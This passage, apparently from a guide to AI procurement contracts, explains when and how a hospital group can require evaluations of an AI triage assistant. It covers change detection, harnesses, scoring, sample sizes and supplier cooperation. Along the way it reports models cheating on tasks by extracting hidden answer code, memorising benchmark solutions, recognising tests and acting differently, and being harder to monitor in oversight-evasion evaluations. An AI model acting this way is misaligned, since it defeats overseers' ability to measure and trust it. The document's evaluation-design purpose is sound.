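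A *change of tools or permissions* affects what the system can do with its answers. Someone other than the integrator or the developer may make the change. If the hospital group's IT staff add a "cancel" function to the appointments system, and the assistant's existing login can use it, the assistant can now cancel appointments even though nobody has changed its software. The trigger should therefore depend on what the assistant can read or alter, and both parties should have to report changes on their side.

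The customer usually knows more than the supplier about a *new use*. Extending the assistant to children is easy to notice because somebody has to decide on it. It is harder to notice when nurses on a busy night shift start using a low urgency rating as a reason to send patients home. The group could look for this by checking each quarter whether the ratings of patients who left without seeing a doctor have changed.

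An *incident* trigger should not require proof that the system caused the harm, because the test is meant to find that out. Near misses are more difficult to cover. If the assistant rates a patient with sepsis as low urgency and the nurse corrects it, the patient comes to no harm and human review has worked. But three such corrections in a month suggest a fault that a tired nurse will eventually miss. A trigger based on the number of similar corrections works better for near misses than a general reference to "serious incidents".

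*Reasonable suspicion of breach* lets the customer act on indirect evidence. Suppose the assistant's explanations suddenly become shorter and arrive faster. The integrator may have switched to a cheaper model without permission, or it may have improved the layout. To get a test, the customer should only have to send dated examples and name the term it thinks the integrator has broken. Some legal systems also let a worried party demand assurance of performance even if the contract has no such clause.

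An *outside finding* about the same model can come from a researcher, another customer or the developer itself. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor in evaluations designed to test whether it could evade oversight (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If the triage assistant ran on Astra and the integrator's safeguards relied on reading the model's written reasoning, this finding would matter a great deal. It would matter much less if the safeguards checked only the model's final answer. The finding should allow a test of the reported problem on the assistant as configured, but not a repeat of every test in the contract.

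A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that calls for a new test or stronger safeguards. Using one to trigger a test is nearly circular, because the customer can rarely show that a model has crossed the threshold without testing it. The parties may also disagree about how to measure the ability. A developer's announcement that it has designated a model as crossing a threshold is easier to prove, so a contract can treat any such designation as the trigger. For example, Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI designated as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

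Even then, the customer may not have the capability in question. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, so an assistant built on the ordinary version might pose little new danger. A proportionate response would be a short test of whether anyone can use the assistant to probe the hospital's network.

### Changes that nobody announces

If the contract gives the hospital group 30 days after a model replacement to demand a test, that right can expire before the group learns of the replacement. A version trigger therefore needs a duty to notify, such as the one in GSA's clause, and the period should run from the notice instead of the change.

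*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) provided the best-known early evidence that hosted models change. The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, were given the same questions. In the first edition of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that an online judge accepted without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

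Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, replied that these figures measured behaviour, not capability. Every number in the first test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the test did not show that either could tell the difference. The June programs often failed because GPT-4 put formatting marks around the code. Chen and his co-authors later added composite numbers to the test, and the fall was then much smaller, from 84% to 51%.

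This criticism refutes the claim that GPT-4 had become less able, but it matters less to a customer deciding when to test. If the triage assistant passed GPT-4's output directly to another program, those formatting marks could have stopped the assistant working. A change in behaviour is enough reason to run a test, which can show whether anything important has got worse.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out a second limitation: the 2023 study compared versions that were openly different. To look for changes under a constant name, they tracked 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a particular model.

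Their method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words or word fragments, which some providers return on request. Every hour the researchers sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first fragment of the reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so they compared averages over adjacent 24-hour windows. They flagged a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

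The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate ranged from about two a year at one provider to none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and several companies may host. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

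The researchers could not confirm that any of the 37 detected changes was a model replacement, because they had no independent record of what the providers did and their method cannot tell a new model from new chips or software. But a sign that something has changed is enough for a contractual trigger. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints its team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. It therefore introduces a method that needs only the text of the reply. The method uses prompts on which the model is almost evenly divided between two first words. When the model's randomness is set to its minimum, even a slight change to the weights can make it choose the same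 word every time.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a switch that a provider, Together AI, had disclosed in its public log. In January 2026, Together AI had begun sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. A customer that did not read the log could have kept using the old name without noticing. Notice should therefore go to a named person at the hospital group, not just onto a web page.

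A duty to notify also cannot cover faults that the supplier has missed. Chauvin and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the problem. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had released no new version and had nothing to announce.

The hospital group should therefore require the integrator to monitor the developer's endpoint and pass on any alarm. The group cannot easily run these methods itself because it reaches the model only through the assistant. It can, however, put the same 50 past cases to the assistant every week. *You've Changed* (2025), another proposal for detecting changes from text, suggests that developers of AI applications share the work through community-run observatories. Hospitals using the same product could share the work in a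 similar way.

### Too many tests or too few

A contract that allows a full test after every change soon becomes unworkable. If the integrator edits the assistant's instructions once a week, and scoring 500 cases takes two nurse-days, testing will take 104 nurse-days a year. The integrator might also put off useful corrections to avoid the tests. But if the contract allows tests only after "major" changes and lets the integrator decide which changes are major, a one-line edit that makes the assistant underrate chest pain may never trigger a test.

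Automatic alarms involve the same trade-off. If a weekly check has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the group can expect two or three false alarms a year. Cutting that chance to 1% reduces them to about one every two years, but the check will then miss more real declines.

The better solution is to respond first with a short test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues propose using their method this way, with frequent checks and a fuller investigation when a check detects a change. The hospital group could run its 50 cases after each small edit and the full 500 only if the results shift. It could then tolerate several false alarms, since each takes perhaps an hour or two, and could make the check most sensitive to urgent cases that the system underrates.

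Large, known changes should trigger the full test immediately. The short check's fifty cases may include only two or three with sepsis, so a dangerous new model could pass. The group has no reason to accept that risk when it knows the developer has replaced the model.

### Borrowing from developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing severe risks, once set numerical triggers for re-evaluating the company's own models. From October 2024, it called for a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the methods. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities also triggered an assessment. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no better way to measure those improvements.

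Its rewritten policy of February 2026 relies instead on Risk Reports, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is tied more to particular changes, and applies to updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also applies when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, for example by allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change means earlier findings no longer reasonably apply.

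The hospital group could not use effective compute as a trigger, because neither it nor the integrator can observe how the developer trains its models. The six-month interval would be much easier to use. It makes sense even for a model that never changes, because people keep finding better prompts and tools, so a system may be able to do things in December that nobody could get it to do in June. OpenAI's rule about deployment would also work well in a contract, since the integrator knows when it gives the assistant a major new feature.

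A new Risk Report calls for reading and asking questions before testing. The frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer may find nothing alarming in a model that has become worse at recognising sepsis. But if a report describes weaker safeguards in the model behind the assistant, the hospital group can treat that as an outside finding.

The group should copy the interval or event it wants into its own schedule, where the developer cannot change it, rather than simply adopt "the developer's safety framework as amended". Anthropic replaced its numerical rule about 16 months after introducing it, well within the life of a three-year contract.

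### The panel that was to verify AGI

The most prominent contractual threshold in the industry concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had commercial rights that depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025).

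The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October still let OpenAI declare AGI but added a requirement that an independent panel of experts verify the declaration. The announcement did not define AGI, name the experts or explain how they would test a system. An earlier agreement had reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A panel applying that definition would have needed financial expertise as much as technical expertise.

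Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to the confidential methods used to develop models, which would otherwise have lasted until 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's APIs, also lasted only until AGI. Microsoft's rights to the models and products would have continued through 2032 regardless, with "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI.

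The term did not last long. In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said the contractual definition and process were unchanged. But under the amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

The April announcement did not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison inferred from its wording about progress that the clause no longer applied. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported the clause's removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that neither the panel nor any formal duty to announce AGI remained.

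OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since supported that reading. At the launch of Astra in September 2026, he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. When asked whether the company was formally declaring it, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Five months earlier, the same remarks might have led Microsoft's lawyers to ask whether the panel should meet.

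The panel protected Microsoft against a false declaration of AGI, which OpenAI stood to gain from making. Most customers do not face that risk. A supplier that would have to pay for a new evaluation may instead prefer not to notice that its system has become more capable. If a customer copied the October design unchanged, the experts would be there only to verify a declaration that the supplier might never make. The customer therefore needs its own right to ask the experts whether the threshold has been crossed.

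The threshold was also hard to apply because any decision on AGI would have moved large sums between the companies, giving the loser a strong reason to contest it. The companies eventually replaced the revenue-share threshold with a date and a cap, which are much easier to prove. An evaluation trigger can be somewhat vague if its only immediate effect is a test, so payments and suspension should depend on the test's result.

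### A schedule for the hospital group

In plain words, the hospital group's schedule might read as follows, with illustrative numbers. "Short check" means the 50 weekly cases, and "full test" means the 500 past cases.

| What happens | Who gives notice | What the group may require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March and 1 September each year | Nobody needs to | A full test |
| The developer changes the model, its precision or the model that receives the requests | The integrator, within two working days of learning of it | A full test of the new version beside the old one |
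| The integrator changes the assistant's instructions, filters or databases | The integrator, before the change | A short check, then a full test if the results shift |
| The assistant becomes able to read or alter something new | Whichever party makes the change, ten days before | A test for actions the assistant should not take |
| Staff use the assistant for a new group of patients or a new decision | The hospital group, before the use starts or as soon as it finds out | At least 200 cases from the new use |
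| A patient comes to serious harm after a low rating, or nurses correct three similar errors in 30 days | Whichever party learns of it, within 24 hours | A test on similar cases, by an outside laboratory if there was serious harm |
| The group has dated examples that suggest a breach, or a monitoring alarm sounds | The group for the examples, the integrator for an alarm in its own monitoring | A short check, then a full test if the results shift |
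| A credible outside finding concerns the same model or a close relative | Whichever party learns of it, within five working days | A test of the reported problem on the assistant |
| The developer assigns the model a higher risk level | The integrator, within five working days of the announcement | A test of whether the assistant gives users the capability concerned |

The group may demand the test within 30 days of receiving notice of the event. If nobody gave notice, the 30 days start when the group discovers the event. The integrator pays for any test that follows a change it should have reported, even if the assistant passes, because the integrator would otherwise save money by not reporting the change.

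When two events occur within the same month, one full test can serve for both, provided it covers the cases each requires. The group may demand at most four full tests a year, not counting tests after a model change or serious harm. The integrator may dispute whether an event occurred or who should pay for the test, but it must let the test go ahead in the meantime.

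## Defining the test and reading its result

The schedule lets the hospital group demand a full test when the developer replaces the model, but it doesn't specify what the assistant must do to pass. If the parties wait to decide this until they have seen the result, each will argue for the reading that suits it. The contract should therefore specify in advance the property measured, the tasks, the harness, the scoring rule, the number of runs and the pass mark. The harness is the software around the model that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts during a test.

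### The property and the tasks

"Accuracy" is too vague a measure for the triage assistant. Suppose that 50 of the 500 past cases are urgent and the assistant rates 480 of the 500 correctly. Its accuracy is 96%, but if all 20 errors are urgent patients rated too low, it has missed 40% of the urgent patients. Both figures are correct, so the integrator could cite the first while the hospital group cites the second. The clause should specify the error that matters and the group of patients in which the parties will count it.

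The parties also need a standard for a correct rating. If a nurse rated a patient as non-urgent and the patient turned out to have sepsis, an assistant that agrees with the nurse is right when judged by the nurse's rating but wrong when judged by the diagnosis. A fair solution is to have two senior nurses rate every case before the test, using only what the department knew when the patient arrived.

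*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns against replacing a defined test with figures that are already collected, using self-driving cars as its example. California made companies report how often their test cars' automated systems disengaged. The companies drove different routes in different conditions, so a low count did not prove that a car was safer. The hospital's equivalent would be the number of ratings that nurses correct, which falls when the assistant improves but also when tired nurses stop checking.

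Faults in individual tasks can spoil a test even when it measures a well-chosen property. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability. Each problem requires a repair to real software, and automatic checks hidden from the model determine whether the repair is correct. OpenAI had three engineers review each problem before releasing the set in 2024.

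OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. The most common fault was that the checks required a detail missing from the problem description. For example, one set of checks rejected any repair that lacked a function called "get_annotation", although the description did not specify that name.

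The 59.4% covers only problems that OpenAI picked because its model found them hard, but it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. A contract that required a score of 90% would therefore have been almost impossible to meet by skill alone. Memory could help, because OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which the model must have seen in training. A supplier whose model remembered the answers might therefore have passed a test that a good model would fail.

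### The harness

A harness can change a score more than a new model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra, published the same day in September 2026, on a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

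The different levels of reasoning effort in the two runs do not explain the gap. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. But within the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, so a clause that names the harness but not the effort setting would leave much open to dispute.

OpenAI had already disputed the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The Standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. OpenAI argued that a test should use the same settings as OpenAI's products. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as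 the fairer way to compare different companies' models, and now publishes both results.

For a customer, the right harness depends on the purpose of the test. A safety evaluation of the triage assistant should use the same settings as the nurses, because the group wants to know how the assistant treats its patients. A capability evaluation should use the best harness that a determined user could build, since a poor one can hide an ability. To compare two versions, the customer must run both in the same harness. Journalists covering Astra compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

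A safety test should also list the reasoning setting separately. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, further trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. The model then gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with step-by-step reasoning on and 42% with it off.

Kaplan damaged this model on purpose, so the hospital group need not expect such a large gap. But an integrator can shorten or switch off the assistant's reasoning to save money, and the assistant may then behave in ways that no test has covered. The group should test both settings or prohibit the integrator from changing the setting without a new test.

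### The scoring rule

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, had to decide how to score cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons from the same runs.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
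|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR did not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. Its usual rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is reasonable, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats might also have been able to do the task honestly. If a contract had set a threshold at 40 hours, the rule for counting cheating attempts would have determined whether the model crossed it.

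The triage assistant could cheat in a simpler way, because it has access to patients' records, and the record of a past case contains the diagnosis that doctors reached later. An assistant that reads the word "sepsis" in a note from the following day will rate the patient as urgent. The testers should cut each record off at the moment of triage. If they discover a leak afterwards, the contract should require them to repeat the case with a clean record, since the original result would mean little whether it was a pass or a failure.

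Marking the answers is easy when they are urgency ratings, which can be compared with the agreed rating, but free-text advice needs a human or another AI model as judge. Kaplan tested his AI judge on medical answers already known to be harmful, and it recognised only 77% of them. A judge that misses harmful answers would make the measured rate of harm too low, which matters a great deal if the contract sets an absolute limit. It matters less in a comparison of two versions, because the judge's errors largely cancel out if it makes the same ones for both. The parties should therefore keep the judge unchanged between tests and have clinicians check a sample of its marks.

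### The number of runs

A small test can easily miss a doubling of the error rate. Suppose that the old version underrates 1% of urgent patients and the new one 2%. Assume that each version gets its own random sample of urgent cases, and that the cases are independent of one another. The group wants a two-sided test at the 5% level, so that two equally good versions would appear different only one time in 20. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of cases for each version:

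n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,320

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference that the group wants to detect. With 500 urgent cases per version, the group could reliably detect a rise from 1% only if the rate reached about 3.7% or more. But its 500 past cases include far fewer urgent ones than that.

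Running each case five times won't solve the group's problem, because if the assistant gets a case wrong once, it will probably get it wrong again. Kaplan asked each of his questions in six different wordings but still treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit. A better way to save effort is to run both versions on the same cases. For example, if their results differ on 1.4% of the cases, roughly 1,100 cases are enough to tell 1% from 2%.

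Running the old version twice is also useful, because an unchanged model's score can vary between runs. When Kaplan ran unchanged models twice, the two results on one set of questions typically differed by about 3 percentage points. If the old version's two scores differ by that much, a similar difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence of a decline.

A different calculation applies when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 trials, that chance is just under 5%. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore support a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, provided the trials are a fair sample of real use. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound, giving 0.6% for 500 clean trials and about 6% for 50.

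A customer that intends to let an AI system act on its own should ask how many runs produced a reported failure rate of zero. OpenAI reports that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in one evaluation, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Thirty runs without a failure would be enough to show a large improvement on 48%, but the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

By the same calculation, stricter promises require more test cases. If the contract requires 95% confidence that the assistant fails less than once in 1,000 cases, somebody has to prepare and score 3,000 cases, and a single failure would raise the number to about 4,740. A hospital group might reasonably pay for that many cases to rule out cancelled appointments, which a program can check, but not for ratings that two nurses have to agree on.

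### The pass mark

Even a numerical limit can have several meanings. Suppose the contract permits the assistant to underrate "no more than 2%" of urgent patients, and the parties test it on 500 independent urgent cases.

| What the limit means | Errors allowed in 500 cases |
|---|---|
| The integrator must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% | 4 |
| The observed rate must not exceed 2% | 10 |
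| The hospital group must show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 2% | 15 |

An assistant with 12 errors fails under the first two readings and passes under the third. The choice of reading also affects how large a test each side wants. The integrator benefits from a small test if the group must prove that the assistant is bad, because a small test can prove very little, but it needs a large one if it must prove that the assistant is good.

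The group could read the test result differently depending on the consequence. An observed rate above 2% should be enough to suspend the assistant. To recover money from the integrator, the group could accept a heavier burden and show that the true rate is above the limit.

Retests need a limit as well. A bad version with a 20% chance of passing each test has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with fresh cases. The integrator should have to change something before retesting, and the report should include every attempt.

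### Benchmark, method or evaluator

A contract can fix the tasks by naming a published benchmark. This is cheap and predictable, since the supplier can run the benchmark before signing. But benchmarks go out of date. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A customer that had followed OpenAI's recommendation in a three-year contract would have been left with a discredited test, unless the contract also included a way to replace it.

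Naming a method for selecting test cases avoids much of this problem. The hospital group could specify 500 urgent cases, drawn at random from the past six months, that two senior nurses have rated and that nobody has used in an earlier test. The cases stay current, and the developer can't have trained on that selection. But the group has to prepare new cases each time, and the integrator may claim that this year's patients were harder. The group can answer that objection by running the old and new versions on the same cases, if the schedule provides for it.

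The parties can also leave the choice of test to an independent evaluator. This works best for problems that nobody foresaw when they signed, such as a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards. The supplier has to accept a test whose difficulty and cost it cannot predict, so the contract should limit the evaluator to named properties and a maximum number of days. The evaluator should also write down the tasks, the scoring rule and the pass mark before seeing any results.

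For the triage assistant, it is best to define routine tests by a method and reserve an evaluator's discretion for serious incidents. A public benchmark of medical questions would be a useful extra check on a new model, but a poor basis for deciding whether to keep using the assistant, because it doesn't cover the hospital's own patients or the integrator's configuration.

#### Secret tasks and the right to contest them

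Keeping the tasks secret also makes them harder to challenge. In response to GSA's undisclosed benchmarks, ACT proposed a general description of what the government would measure. That may not be enough, because the SWE-bench audit found faults in individual checks, and a supplier could not have found them if told only that the test measured "the ability to repair real software".

The integrator therefore needs to see some of the cases after a failed test. The evaluator can deposit a sealed copy of the cases before the test, so that nobody can alter them later. If the assistant fails, an expert acting for the integrator promises to keep the cases secret and then examines the ones the assistant got wrong. The evaluator then replaces every case the expert has seen. The group loses part of its secret set only when the assistant fails, and the integrator gets a chance to show that a case was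 unfair.

That expert has no reason to look for mistaken passes, which can be common. Engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro tasks for OpenAI judged that 9.4% had checks too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The evaluator should therefore also review a random sample of the passes.

The contract also has to specify who decides whether a case is faulty, because careful reviewers disagree. In the same audit, OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 27.4% of the tasks as broken and the engineers counted 34.1%. In the hospital group's contract, a third senior nurse, chosen by both parties and unaware of how the assistant answered, could decide.

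### Why a pass proves less than a failure

If the assistant rates a patient with clear signs of sepsis as non-urgent, and the case and scoring are sound, the group has found a fault. But even if the assistant passes all 500 cases, it may still have faults in cases that nobody thought to include, such as patients who describe their symptoms through a relative. The 95% bound in the earlier calculation would not cover those patients, however many cases the group ran.

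*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions that must hold before a reassuring result can justify confidence that a model lacks dangerous abilities. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Their tasks must be good substitutes for the real danger, so that a model that fails a task could not do the dangerous thing another way. The testers must also have gotten the model to show its full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions. A customer can, with little effort, ask the same of whoever writes the test report.

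The asymmetry can be reversed in tests for dangerous abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model unable to do a test task is probably safe in that respect, while one that can do it is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti's argument holds when the task is an easier and unavoidable step towards the harm. But a failed test is weak evidence of safety if the testers did not bring out the model's full ability.

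Even experienced testers can fail to draw out a model's full abilities, which researchers call weak elicitation. Anyone who had seen only Astra's score in the Standard harness would have underestimated what it could do with better memory. A report that finds no dangerous ability should therefore list the testers' tools, prompts, number of attempts and spending. It should also say if they had to test the model with its safeguards on, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

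#### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on models they had trained to take fewer covert actions. The models took fewer, but their written reasoning often showed that they knew they were being tested, and this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement.

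Later work shows that current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best in its family. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activations differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined.

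Neither result shows that models act on this ability without prompting, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kaplan found as much change on his most test-like questions as on the others. He also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. But he mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A contract should allow for that outcome and should not count an inconclusive test as a pass.

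A system that recognizes it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it recognizes that its actions have no consequences. An integrator could contest a failed test on this ground, for example if the assistant cancelled appointments in a test calendar where the patients had names like "Test Patient 1". Both parties therefore benefit from a realistic test.

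The hospital group is unusually well placed to provide a realistic test, because its past cases came from real patients. It should keep the nurses' abbreviations and spelling mistakes, fill the test calendar with plausible bookings, and avoid account names that contain the word "evaluation". It could also send the assistant copies of the current day's cases without showing the assistant's answers to the nurses on duty. If the assistant does much better on the prepared cases than on these copies, after allowing for differences between the patients, the group should rely on the results from the copies.

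## Getting the supplier and its own suppliers to cooperate

The hospital group can prepare its test cases alone, but it needs help to run them properly. The integrator has to copy the live system and open the accounts. The developer controls some of what the testers need, but the group's contract binds only the integrator.

### What a tester needs

| What the tester needs | What can go wrong without it | Who can provide it |
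|---|---|---|
| Accounts with high enough limits | At 500 cases a day, a test of 3,000 cases takes six days | The integrator, within the developer's own limits |
| A stable test environment | Someone edits the instructions halfway through, so the two halves of the test measure different systems | The integrator for its own software, the developer for the model |
| Documentation | Nobody can tell which model version or reasoning setting produced a result | The integrator for its own work, the developer for the model |
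| Staff who can answer questions | The tester mistakes a broken database connection for poor judgement | Mainly the integrator |
| Permission to attempt misuse | The monitoring software treats the test as an attack and blocks the account | Both |

The contract should put a number on each of these, such as 3,000 cases in a day, no edits for ten working days and an answer to questions within one working day. A term like "reasonable access" is too easy to dispute. The daily limit should count cases, not requests to the model, because if the assistant calls the model four times for each patient, 3,000 cases need 12,000 requests.

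Permission to attempt misuse is the item most likely to conflict with the rest of the contract. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a guide to contracts with AI vendors, recommends giving the customer a right to run red-team tests in trials before launch and banning attempts to circumvent the system's safeguards. Red-team testing involves such attempts, so a contract containing both terms needs an exception for authorised tests. The exception should also cover tests after launch.

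### How hard the supplier has to try, and who pays

Suppliers often promise "efforts" to help rather than the help itself. Suppose the hospital group wants to compare the old model with the new one, and the integrator has promised to make efforts to allow this. The developer is about to retire the old model but will keep it available for another month for €8,000.

With "reasonable efforts", the integrator would have to ask the developer, but might be entitled to refuse a fee that was out of proportion to the contract. "Commercially reasonable efforts" suggests the integrator may also weigh the fee against its own profit. "Best efforts" would probably require it to pay, unless the payment threatened its business.

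Courts don't apply this ranking uniformly. Blackpool Airport had promised the airline Jet2 its best endeavours to promote Jet2's cheap flights. In 2012, the English Court of Appeal held that this required the airport to handle flights outside its normal hours, even at a loss. But in *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), the Delaware Supreme Court read both "commercially reasonable efforts" and "reasonable best efforts" as a duty to take all reasonable steps. A customer may therefore gain nothing by negotiating for the stronger phrase, because the weaker one may already commit the supplier to more than it intended.

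The hospital group should avoid efforts standards wherever the integrator controls the outcome. The integrator can promise to provide a copy of its own software, the accounts and an engineer. An efforts duty is fairer for anything that depends on the developer, and the contract can spell out the steps. It might require the integrator to ask the developer in writing within two working days, pay up to €10,000 for extended access, and forward the reply.

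The engineer's time will usually cost more than running the model. In an invented but plausible budget, running 500 cases through both versions costs €50 in model fees, and three days of an engineer's time costs €2,400. The group's contract already requires the integrator to pay for a test after a model change and the group to pay for most others. It should also fix a daily rate for the engineer, because an integrator that doesn't want a test could otherwise quote €20,000 for its help. If the group pays an agreed rate, the integrator would struggle to claim that helping is commercially unreasonable. A small integrator may still have nobody free when the group requests a test, so the contract can let it choose a start date within, say, ten days.

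### Where the hospital's demand stops

On 1 May, the developer announces a new model and says it will switch off the old one on 31 May. The hospital group demands the side-by-side test in its contract schedule and also wants testers to try to talk the assistant into cancelling other patients' appointments. Within a week, the integrator has copied its instructions, filters and databases into a test environment and assigned an engineer.

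It then has to ask the developer whether the old model can stay available until the test ends, what has changed in the new one, and whether the testers may try to bypass the model's safeguards. The developer may well be willing to help, but it probably has no duty to.

If the developer were Anthropic, for example, the integrator would normally have accepted its *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under these terms, Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise to help with a customer's test. The customer, however, "must cooperate with reasonable requests for information from Anthropic" about its own compliance with the usage rules. Anthropic can end the agreement for convenience with 30 days' notice, and can change the terms by posting an update, which takes effect after 30 days.

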